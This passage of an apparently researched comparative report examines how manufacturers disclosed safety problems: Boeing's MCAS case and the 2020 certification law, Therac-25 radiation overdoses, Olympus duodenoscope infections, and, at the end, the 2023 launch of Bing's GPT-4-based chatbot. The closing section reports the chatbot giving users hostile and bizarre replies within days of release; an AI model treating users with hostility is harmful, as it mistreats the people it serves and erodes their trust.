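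A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. At his trial in Fort Worth, prosecutors argued that he had hidden what he learned in the simulator so that Boeing would not lose money on training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, that he had been writing about a malfunctioning simulator, and that Boeing and the government had made him a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts of fraud.

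Forkner's acquittal is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admission. The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which does not establish that he was honest. But Boeing's admission was never tested in court, and blaming two middle-ranking pilots suited a company whose senior managers had approved the redesign. On this evidence, the technical pilots probably withheld something important in 2017, but they could do so because Boeing's engineers and the FAA's own staff had left them as the training group's main source of information.

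The case against Boeing lasted longer than the one against Forkner. In May 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the terms in December. In May 2025, the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families.

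O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that he did not think the agreement would secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public, but that he had no power to refuse the government's request. Lawyers for some of the families said they would appeal. No one has gone to prison over MCAS, and no court has found after a trial that Boeing deceived the FAA.

### What manufacturers must now disclose

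Congress changed the rules before any of these cases began. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020 with support from both parties, although Republicans on the House committee had not endorsed the staff's report. According to WHYY, their senior member, Sam Graves, complained that the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there".

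Under the Act, a company that applies for or holds a certificate for an airliner must give the FAA the following, even where the agency has delegated the work to the company's own employees:

- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed, or operate a critical flight control, without a command from the pilots
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
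- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- a safety assessment of these systems, and any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what the company has already submitted.

MCAS would have fallen under the first and third of these, and its extension to low speed under the last. The test pilot's result probably falls under the second, although a company could argue, as Boeing in effect did, that it did not expect real crews to be so slow. Companies that knowingly break the rules face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

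Pilots and airlines get their information from the manual. The FAA must make sure that the manual describes any system that can act on the flight controls without a command, and tells crews what to do if that system fails. The FAA could no longer lawfully grant the request Forkner made in March 2016.

The Act also restricts promises like the one Boeing made to Southwest. The FAA must independently review a manufacturer's proposals for pilot training. Until the FAA has set the requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates tied to the amount of training, and it must include a clear disclaimer with any assurance it gives them about training.

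The Act requires the FAA to form a team from several disciplines to review an application for an airliner's certificate, so that the agency's own specialists work together. But the disclosure duties apply to manufacturers, and would not have required the FAA to tell airlines or pilots about its December 2018 estimate.

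## Therac-25: what the manufacturer told hospitals about radiation overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses of radiation. Two died of their injuries, and a third, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications from the overdose. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. The hospitals saw the harm first, whereas Boeing had known about MCAS before most airlines did. Each hospital knew only about its own patients, while AECL heard from one hospital after another and told two of them that it knew of no other cases.

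Most of the public record comes from Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer then studying for a doctorate. They compiled *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

### A machine that relied on software

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays produced from that beam. AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built two less powerful models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. Those models kept their hardware interlocks, devices that stop the beam from coming on when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer, left out many of the interlocks and relied on software for the same checks. It installed eleven machines, five in the United States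 and six in Canada, and the first were treating patients by 1983.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from the Therac-6. In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety by listing possible failures and estimating how likely each was. AECL left out remaining programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them, and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

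The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not test the machine either. It let manufacturers sell a new device if they could show that it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Huff (2003), in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, calls the claim of equivalence optimistic for a machine whose safety checks had mostly been moved into software, but 94 per cent of devices reached the market this way in 1984.

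### How fast typing caused an overdose

For electron treatment, the Therac-25 produced a fairly weak beam and used magnets to spread it over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converted it to X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right parts into the path of the beam. The basic danger in such a machine is that the strong beam could come on while the X-ray parts are out of the way.

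At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, it happened like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The software registered that she had finished and loaded the settings for the strong beam.
2. It then began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
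4. The software looked for changes only during the first of several short delays that made up the eight seconds. It missed hers and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, did read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The screen showed the corrected prescription, marked as verified, and the words "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, a narrow beam of X-ray strength hit the patient.

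The screen then showed an underdose. The beam was so concentrated that it saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, and they gave a low reading. At Tyler the screen showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. Later simulations put the real dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It classed the fault as a pause, the less serious of its two kinds of shutdown, so the operator could restart treatment by pressing "P" for proceed. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. Operators saw the codes constantly. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times for a low dose rate. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose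 a patient.

A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. The turntable had a third position, with a mirror and a light, for lining up the patient. While the operator set up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the lining-up position. No ion chamber was in place there, so the screen showed no dose.

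### Six overdoses

The table shows what AECL had heard by the time it answered each hospital. Someone at the company had this information, though not necessarily the person who replied.

| Hospital and date | What staff saw | What AECL already knew | What AECL told the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | Patient said the machine had burned her; weeks later, matching red marks on her chest and back | No earlier injury on record | The beam could not come on without spreading properly |
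| Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton, 26 July 1985 | "No dose" on screen after each of five attempts; burning and swelling at the hip | The Kennestone physicist's question about an unspread beam | A switch had probably failed; after repairs, the machine was at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima Valley Memorial, December 1985 | Striped reddening on the hip | The Hamilton injury; probably the Kennestone patient's lawsuit | The machine could not have caused the damage; apparently no similar cases |
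| East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, 21 March 1986 | "Malfunction 54"; patient in pain, pounding on the door | Hamilton, the lawsuit and Yakima's report | An overdose was impossible; no known accidents; perhaps an electrical fault |
| East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, 11 April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" again; patient felt "fire" on his face | All of the above and the first Tyler case | At first, that it could not reproduce the fault; then, that it had measured 25,000 rads |
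| Yakima Valley Memorial, 17 January 1987 | No dose on screen; burning in the chest, then a striped burn | All five earlier cases | It had found a second software fault |

Within weeks, the Kennestone physicist, Tim Still, came close to working out what had happened. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), an article for the Canadian magazine *Saturday Night*, reports that when he saw the mark on the patient's back, he told her it looked like the place where an electron beam had left her body. He stayed late trying to make the machine repeat the overdose but could not. He had already asked AECL whether the beam could come on without spreading, and its engineers had replied three days later that it could not.

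After the Hamilton overdose, AECL sent an engineer, suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, and improved the switches on all the machines. It then wrote to hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". But AECL had never reproduced the failure, and in its final accident report to the FDA it admitted that it could not be sure of the cause and could "only suspect" it.

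That claim influenced Yakima's response to the next injury. The staff considered the trays that shaped the beam and then chemotherapy as possible causes, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on the patient's skin. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. On 24 February its technical support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. He added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage" to this or any other patient, and said he had referred the matter to the company's Hazards Committee. Yakima recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out the machine because of the promised improvement in safety. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that people in general seem to trust a calculated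 number more than experience.

At Tyler, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom broken on the day of the first overdose, so the operator did not know that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up to find help. She pressed "P" to resume treatment, and the beam hit him again. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without finding the fault. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25. Tyler hired an independent firm to examine AECL's theory of an electrical fault. The firm found no such fault, and Tyler put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second man. He died within three weeks, and the first patient died that summer.

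### The lawsuit AECL did not connect

The Kennestone patient sued AECL and the hospital in the autumn of 1985. Leveson and Turner date the lawsuit to 13 November, and Huff, in *Therac-25 Timeline*, to 18 November. As Still recalled it, she sued in October and AECL received formal notice in November. But in August 1986, AECL's quality assurance manager wrote to the FDA that the lawsuit had arrived in March 1986, and that nobody had reported the incident to the company before then, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

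If the November date is right, AECL had official notice of an alleged overdose three months before its support supervisor wrote to Yakima. Huff found no evidence that anyone passed the news to the engineers or others who answered later reports. The FDA's investigators thought AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. Administrators would have known about the lawsuit, technical support answered Yakima's letter, and engineers visited Hamilton and Tyler, so an honest person in any of these jobs could have known about only one or two of the cases.

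AECL had also seen a fault involving the cursor key before. Its quality control manager testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem in the mode technicians used for servicing in early 1985 and again that summer, one of those times at Kennestone. AECL thought it had fixed the problem each time. Nobody can now tell whether it was related to the fault at Tyler.

The information gap inside AECL explains why the company did not mention the lawsuit much better than it explains why the company did not mention Hamilton. AECL had modified every machine, including Yakima's, because of the Hamilton accident, and the people who serviced the machines must have known why. They may not have known that the accident had injured a patient, but somebody in the company did. On 1 August 1985 AECL wrote to four American hospitals, telling them to check the turntable by eye before each treatment,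 but did not mention the injury.

### What Canada's regulator asked for

The Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau found more wrong with the Therac-25 than AECL did. After the Hamilton overdose, Gordon Symonds, the bureau's head of advanced X-ray systems, examined the whole design and found faults in both the hardware and the software. On 8 November 1985 the bureau told AECL to make changes to comply with Canadian law. One change was to make operators reset the machine completely after a dose-rate malfunction instead of pressing "P". That month the bureau also asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, which a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September. In January 1986 the clinic's lawyer asked for the device too, and reported four more incidents with the turntable.

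AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three but did not install the device. *Medical Devices*, a later version of the account in Leveson's book *Safeware* (1995), adds that the Hamilton clinic fitted one itself. Symonds told Leveson and Turner that the bureau's demands were still pending when the Tyler accidents changed everyone's priorities, and that AECL would otherwise have had to comply.

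An independent check on the turntable would probably have prevented the last overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong place. It would probably not have prevented the two at Tyler, where the turntable was correctly set for electrons but the beam was too strong. Requiring a full reset might have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst. The regulator's request was therefore a sound warning that the machine relied too much on software, though the regulator had not foreseen the fault that killed the men at Tyler.

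The FDA knew less, although AECL had told it about Hamilton and it had audited the changes to the switches. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not hear about Kennestone until after the Tyler accidents, and no government agency knew of the first Yakima injury. American rules then required manufacturers to report serious injuries, so it seems AECL had to report a lawsuit's allegation of severe burns. Congress did not put a similar duty on hospitals until 1990.

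### How the hospitals put the accidents together

Hager took the Tyler machine out of use immediately after the second overdose and worked through the weekend with the operator, who remembered which keys she had pressed. They found that the error message appeared only if she edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When AECL's engineer rang the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

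On 15 April AECL reported the accidents to the FDA and wrote to every hospital with a Therac-25. It told them to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the switch, but did not say why. The FDA had already begun to investigate, after hearing about Tyler from the Texas health department. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to write to the hospitals again, because the first letter had not described the defect or the danger and its tone was not urgent enough.

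Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, tried to reproduce the software error found at Tyler on a Therac-20, an older model. For years, fuses had blown on his machine whenever new students started using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same error, and that the machine's hardware had shut the beam off each time, so these near misses had looked like a problem with fuses. The FDA passed his finding on to other Therac-20 users.

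In August 1986 the physicists who ran Therac-25s formed a users' group and met at a conference in Seattle. According to Rose, they learned from one another about the accidents, including the one at Kennestone, which had only just come to light. All the users there complained that they were getting incomplete information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Some hospitals had already added their own safety devices, and AECL called one of these devices redundant. The group started a newsletter, in which Still listed eight problems he had found and asked whether the machine relied too much on software for safety.

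The machines stayed in use while AECL and the FDA argued over the repairs. Symonds told Rose that telling a hospital not to use the machine meant telling a patient, "you can't have your treatment." After the second Yakima overdose, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machines, a recommendation that lasted from February to August 1987.

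In March 1987 the users, AECL and the regulators met in Toronto, with lawyers present, and reviewed all six overdoses. The physicists insisted on hardware that would cut off the beam whatever the software did. AECL's final plan included an independent circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse and an interlock on the turntable. When Yakima's physicist later reinstalled the old software and disconnected the other safety devices one by one, the monitor that measured each pulse still shut the machine down.

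### Mistake or deception

AECL's engineers had some excuse for thinking an overdose impossible. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before its first accident. The fault there occurred only when an operator made a particular mistake and corrected it within eight seconds, and the Yakima fault only when an operator pressed a button at one exact moment. Engineers who tested the machine at a normal pace saw it work, and its instruments indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The company did not hide the Hamilton accident from regulators, and it repaired what it thought had failed. Hospitals were also unsure. The Kennestone patient's doctors kept sending her for more treatment on the same machine, and the Hamilton clinic did not formally conclude that its patient had received an overdose until February 1987.

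This excuses AECL's claim that an overdose was impossible, though the company made it too confidently. But AECL could have checked its own files for injuries to other patients without reproducing a fault. If Hager reported accurately what AECL told him in March 1986, it was false. Somebody at AECL knew of the injury at Hamilton, and Yakima had written about a suspected overdose seven weeks earlier. Rose quotes an unnamed source at the hospital who believed that AECL's people knew the machine could hurt someone when they said it could not.

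The letter to Yakima is more ambiguous. "Similar damage" might have meant striped burns, as Rose suggests, and the word "apparently" left room for doubt. The letter was still badly misleading, because the Hamilton patient had also suffered a hip burn while being treated for the same cancer.

Still made a more serious allegation. He told Rose that after he mentioned the burn to colleagues and a professional organisation, he received an "intimidating phone call from AECL" warning him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. Rose published this nine years after the accident, and Leveson and Turner do not mention it. Still called himself a troublemaker, but he also told Rose that the FDA had been too hard on the company, so he does not seem to have held much of a grudge against it. If the call happened as he described, AECL knew that he was blaming its machine for an injury, which is hard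 to reconcile with its statement to the FDA that nobody had reported the incident before the lawsuit. It would also mean that AECL had discouraged the one physicist who was trying to warn others directly.

On the documents alone, the clearest case of concealment is AECL's August 1985 letter to American hospitals. An injury prompted the letter, but the letter did not mention it, even though the hospitals were treating patients with the same machine. AECL may have left the injury out because it feared being sued, or because it had not confirmed the cause. The later assurances could have come from people who did not know the full history, though in the Tyler case that is hard, but not impossible, to believe of the quality assurance manager.

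The omissions mattered most at Tyler. If Hager had known about Hamilton and Yakima, he might well have kept the machine out of use after the first overdose, and the second patient would then have lived longer. He still would not have known which keys caused the fault, and AECL had the same reports and did not find it.

### What remains uncertain

Leveson and Turner say they could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software, managed its staff or controlled quality, so they inferred most of it from letters and other documents. They tried to report only what original documents supported, but warn that those documents may be wrong. Their explanation of the Tyler fault is a clarified version of the one AECL gave the FDA, and they say it leaves questions unanswered.

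Nobody carefully investigated the Kennestone overdose. The exact doses are unknown, because the same fault delivered very different amounts on different machines. Rose attributes the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents to the counter, but Leveson and Turner say nobody can determine which errors caused the first three overdoses. AECL's employees could tell lawyers nothing about the programmer's training, and the lawsuit in which lawyers tried to question him was settled before they could. A trial might have shown who at AECL had read the Hamilton file before the visit to Tyler, but every case settled.

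Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, as Rose points out, so she was not a wholly detached observer. AECL told Rose that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places and did not give the company enough credit for its fast response. When Rose asked which parts were wrong, the company's spokesman declined to say.

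## Olympus duodenoscopes: infection reports between manufacturer, hospitals and the FDA

The American hospitals that used the Therac-25 had no federal duty to report a suspected overdose. Congress imposed a reporting duty on hospitals in 1990, but it did not lead to a prompt warning when duodenoscopes spread infections between 2012 and 2015. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria were passing from patient to patient on scopes that hospitals had cleaned as instructed. Olympus, the Japanese company which made the model at the centre of the outbreaks, had an independent expert's report on the problem in the summer of 2012. The FDA did not warn American hospitals until February 2015.

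### Who must report what

A September 1984 rule first required manufacturers and importers to report, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the requirement to distributors and to hospitals, which the law calls user facilities. The table combines the hospital duties listed in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* with the manufacturers' duties as summarised by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

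| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction | FDA, voluntarily | None |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
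| Manufacturer | New information about an event already reported | FDA | A supplemental report |

The Act also required hospitals to send a summary of their reports, at first every six months (FDA, *Medical Device Reporting*, 2014).

Under these rules, a hospital whose patient survives a serious infection is required to report it only to the manufacturer, and the FDA learns of it if the manufacturer passes the report on. Nobody has to tell the other hospitals that use the device. The FDA publishes the reports in an online database, but hospitals have to search it themselves.

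The duty to report begins when someone has information that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to the harm. User error counts too, so a hospital that blamed its own cleaning still had to report.

### Why cleaning was not enough

Doctors use a duodenoscope, a flexible tube, to reach the ducts that drain bile and pancreatic juice into the small intestine. They pass it through the patient's mouth and stomach, then feed fine instruments through it to remove a gallstone or open a duct blocked by a tumour. A small lever at the tip, called the elevator, tilts the instruments into the duct. The trade magazine MD+DI describes the procedure as the least invasive way to drain the ducts. Without it, many patients would need surgery.

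The ducts normally contain very few bacteria, so a dirty tip can do great harm by carrying bacteria into them from the gut, which is full of them. Between patients, staff brush the scope by hand and soak it in disinfectant because it cannot withstand the steam that hospitals use on surgical tools. Disinfectant kills only the bacteria it touches, so those under dried fluid in the crevices around the elevator can survive until the next patient.

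In older models, the wire that moves the elevator ran through an open channel that staff had to flush. Manufacturers then sealed the channel to keep fluid out. Olympus's sealed model, the TJF-Q180V, went on sale in 2010 with a cap on the tip that staff could not remove. If the seal leaked, no brush could reach the fluid behind it, so a hospital could follow the cleaning instructions perfectly and still have a contaminated scope.

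### The investigation in Rotterdam

In early 2012 doctors at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam found an unusual number of patients with the same drug-resistant strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. The outbreak ended after they traced it to a TJF-Q180V and stopped using the model. The US Senate report on the outbreaks counts 30 patients, while the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes* gives about 22. The hospital's doctors later reported finding the strain in 30 patients, 22 of whom had been treated with the scope, so both figures can be right.

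An expert from Delft University of Technology examined the scope. According to the Justice Department, he found cracks, corners and crevices in the tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean. He recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes, new cleaning instructions and better seals. Olympus had his report by the summer of 2012.

Two French hospitals had outbreaks the same year. Five patients at Kremlin-Bicêtre caught *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in July, and three at the Clinique de Bercy caught *Escherichia coli* in November. Olympus sent the FDA initial reports about Rotterdam and Bercy, but when it learned more, it did not send the supplemental reports that the law required. It did not report the Kremlin-Bicêtre infections.

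The FDA therefore knew about the Rotterdam infections but not the expert's findings. Infections after a procedure on sick patients could have resulted from poor cleaning at one hospital. The Delft report pointed to the design, which was the same at every hospital using the model. The FDA lacked the information that showed how serious the problem was, as BP did at Macondo when it received the foam test results without a verdict on them.

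### What Olympus told its customers

In January 2013 Olympus wrote to its European customers about the infections and the need to clean the tip with particular care. A manager at its American subsidiary asked the head office in Tokyo whether to tell customers in the United States as well. In February the head office replied that there was no need to contact them all, because Olympus had assessed the risk as acceptable, but that staff could respond to customers who asked. These emails became public in 2016 through lawsuits over the infections.

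American hospitals could hardly have asked about outbreaks in Rotterdam and Paris that they had never heard of. Engineers at the FAA, the aviation regulator, were in the same position with Boeing's internal analysis of MCAS. But Boeing's information was scattered, whereas the people in Tokyo who answered this email knew about the infections and the warning sent to Europe, and decided not to send one to the United States. They may have believed their own risk assessment, but American hospitals did not get the chance that European hospitals had to judge the risk for themselves.

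### Sixteen hospitals

The first known American outbreak came in 2012. In 2013, 39 patients in Illinois turned out to be carrying a rare resistant strain of *Escherichia coli*, most of them after a procedure with a duodenoscope at the same hospital. Pentax, an Olympus competitor, made that scope, so Olympus's silence cannot explain this outbreak. Investigators from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found no lapse in the cleaning.

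At Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, at least 32 patients were infected between 2012 and 2014. Eleven of them died, though many had already been seriously ill. The hospital worked with local health officials and the CDC, and began testing its scopes for bacteria and keeping each one out of use until the result was clear. The public and most other hospitals learned of the outbreak from the press in January 2015.

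Infections spread by a duodenoscope are hard to link because patients fall ill days or weeks after the procedure, often on different wards, and many are already so sick that an infection is no surprise. Only a laboratory comparison of the bacteria can show that the cases are connected. A hospital that finds a cluster has good reason to check its own staff's cleaning first, since poor cleaning is a common cause of infections from scopes. A single hospital cannot tell a design flaw from its own cleaning errors unless it knows that other hospitals followed the same cleaning instructions and also had infections.

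In January 2016 the Democratic staff of the Senate's health committee published *Preventable Tragedies*, the fullest count of the outbreaks up to then. The staff found at least 25 incidents between 2012 and spring 2015 that had sickened at least 250 people. Medical Xpress' *Report finds more infections from dirty scopes at hospitals* (2016) notes that the cases came from four countries and ten American states, and that the FDA had earlier linked the scopes to 142 infections. Three months later the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) cited FDA data suggesting an even larger problem. The counts kept rising because each depended on who had reported infections.

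Senate staff examined outbreaks at at least 16 American hospitals and found that none appeared to have filed the required federal report correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). The staff wrote that this left the FDA "with an inaccurate picture of the frequency and severity" of the outbreaks.

The hospitals' failure to report looks more like ignorance than concealment. Several of them had called in health departments or the CDC, which a hospital trying to hide an outbreak would have avoided. After the outbreaks, FDA inspectors visited 17 hospitals and found that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries, and that staff often did not know the rules or had no training in them. The FDA thought these hospitals were typical. Twenty-five years after the Act created the duty to report, doing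 so was evidently still not routine at many hospitals. Doctors and infection-control staff were used to telling health departments about an outbreak and could easily miss the separate form for the device's manufacturer.

In 2017, a Seattle jury held both Olympus and the Virginia Mason hospital responsible in a lawsuit by the widow of a patient who had died after the outbreak there. The hospital argued that Olympus had not kept it informed. Jurors ordered Olympus to pay the hospital $6.6 million for failing to warn it adequately, and the hospital to pay the family $1 million. They rejected the claim that the scope's design was unsafe.

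### What the FDA knew

The FDA had sources other than the hospitals' forms. In the autumn of 2013 the CDC told it about a possible link between duodenoscopes and resistant bacteria. The FDA investigated and found that infections were occurring even where staff had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

In late 2013 or early 2014, more than three years after Olympus began selling the TJF-Q180V, the FDA discovered that it had never cleared the scope for sale. A manufacturer that changes a device must apply for a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety, but the manufacturer makes that judgement first. Olympus had decided that its sealed scope did not need one. The FDA asked for an application, which Olympus submitted in October 2014. The scope stayed on the market in the meantime because, the FDA later explained, withdrawing it would have left hospitals without enough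 duodenoscopes.

The FAA had similarly relied on Boeing to identify what was new about the 737 MAX. An earlier FDA review might still have missed the flaw in the scope, because the agency was not yet asking for the kind of cleaning evidence it began to demand in 2015. But it would have given reviewers a reason to look at the seal.

The FDA warned hospitals on 19 February 2015, more than a year after the CDC's message. The Los Angeles Times had already reported an outbreak at the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center, where seven patients were infected and three of them died. The Senate staff found that at least 195 patients across the country had been infected by the time of the warning.

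This weakens the argument that better reporting would have been enough. If Olympus had filed the Delft findings in 2012, the FDA would have had an explanation for the infections before most of the American cases occurred, and could have connected it with what it learned from the CDC in 2013. But the FDA had strong evidence by the end of 2013 and still held back a general warning. The Act set deadlines for hospitals and manufacturers to report, but no rule set one for the FDA to warn hospitals.

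### The guilty plea

On 10 December 2018 Olympus Medical Systems, the subsidiary that made the scopes, pleaded guilty in federal court in Newark to three misdemeanours. It admitted that it had not filed the two supplemental reports and the one initial report about the European outbreaks. Under American law a device is misbranded if its manufacturer has not filed a required report on it, and shipping a misbranded device is a crime. Olympus had shipped hundreds of TJF-Q180Vs in the United States between August 2012 and October 2014, for a gross profit of about $33 million. It paid an $80 million fine and forfeited $5 million.

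The company admitted little beyond the missing forms. *Olympus Medical Systems takes guilty plea deal in scope case* (Dworetzky, 2018) quotes its statement, which acknowledges the three failures. When Senate staff published their findings, Olympus had said that it did not agree with all of their conclusions but was reviewing their recommendations, MD+DI reported. The plea did not settle whether Olympus intended to mislead anyone, because the crime does not require that intention.

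The stronger evidence of concealment concerns Hisao Yabe, who ran the quality division and was Olympus's top regulatory official, with duties that included reporting adverse events in the United States. He pleaded guilty to one count, admitting that he knew the company had to file a supplemental report about Rotterdam and that he was involved in its failure to file either that report or the Delft findings. His conduct meets the definition of concealment used here because he knew what had to be reported, whereas the people at AECL who answered hospitals may not have seen the files on earlier injuries. Yabe's motive is less clear. One of the prosecutors spoke of "a quest for profits", but Olympus had filed the initial report on Rotterdam, so it was not trying to hide the outbreak altogether.

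In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement with Olympus Medical Systems Corporation* (2018), the two sides accepted that direct harm to specific people from the missing reports "has not been established", and the government did not seek restitution. This is a narrow legal point, because to prove such harm, prosecutors would have had to show what the FDA would have done with the reports and that a particular patient would then have escaped infection.

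The agreement also required Olympus to write to every American healthcare provider that had received the scope in those years. The prescribed letter, due within 90 days of sentencing, said that Olympus had failed to report "three European adverse events". It linked to the court documents but did not name the hospitals, mention infections or describe what the Delft expert had found. AECL's 1985 letter telling American hospitals to check the Therac-25's turntable likewise did not mention the patient whose injury had prompted it.

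An outside expert had to check Olympus's reporting for three years, and the company had to review whether it had used the right route to market for its other endoscopes that enter sterile parts of the body.

### Testing the scopes instead of waiting for reports

In October 2015 the FDA ordered the three companies that sold duodenoscopes in the United States, Olympus, Pentax and Fujifilm, to study how often scopes were still contaminated after hospitals had cleaned them. The studies did not depend on a doctor connecting an infection with a device, but in March 2018 the FDA sent all three companies warning letters for falling behind on them. Olympus had already redesigned the seal on the TJF-Q180V. The FDA cleared the new version in January 2016, and Olympus recalled the existing scopes to repair them.

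The first results came out on the day Olympus pleaded guilty, and Drugwatch's *‘Superbug’ Outbreaks Lead to $85M in Fines, Possible Prison Time* (2018) called the FDA's report disappointing. Up to 3 per cent of properly collected samples contained the kinds of bacteria most likely to cause disease, such as *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. By April 2019 the figure was up to 5.4 per cent. A contaminated scope does not always infect the next patient, but hospitals had been using these scopes believing they were clean.

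In August 2019 the FDA advised hospitals to move to duodenoscopes with disposable parts, which make cleaning the tip easier or unnecessary. In April 2022 it reported interim results showing contamination in 0.5 per cent of samples from one such model, compared with up to 6 per cent for older designs.

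## Bing's chatbot, 2022-23: what OpenAI and Microsoft each knew before release

Olympus and AECL heard from the hospitals that used the devices they made, but complaints about an AI model often go to a different company from the one that made it. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and within days users were publishing hostile and bizarre replies from it. The chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it) that OpenAI had made but not yet released. Someone had posted similar replies on Microsoft's forum eleven weeks before the launch, and OpenAI had reportedly told Microsoft that it was moving too fast.

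### The two companies and their safety board

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was the developer, the company that trains a model. Microsoft was the deployer, the company that uses a model in its own product. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied the computers OpenAI used to develop its models.

In a policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described how it and OpenAI checked new models. The companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found and the tests they had run. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. It wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4.

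Microsoft needed its own review of Bing's chatbot because it had combined OpenAI's model with search results, filters and hidden instructions on how to behave. A hostile reply could therefore come from the way OpenAI had trained the model or from something Microsoft had done with it. OpenAI knew more about the model, but Microsoft could more easily see what Bing's users were getting.

The evidence about what each company knew before the launch ranges from a surviving document to hearsay.

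| Date | Event | Who knew before the launch | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2020 | Microsoft tests a chat feature code-named Sydney in India | Microsoft | Microsoft's statement in February 2023 |
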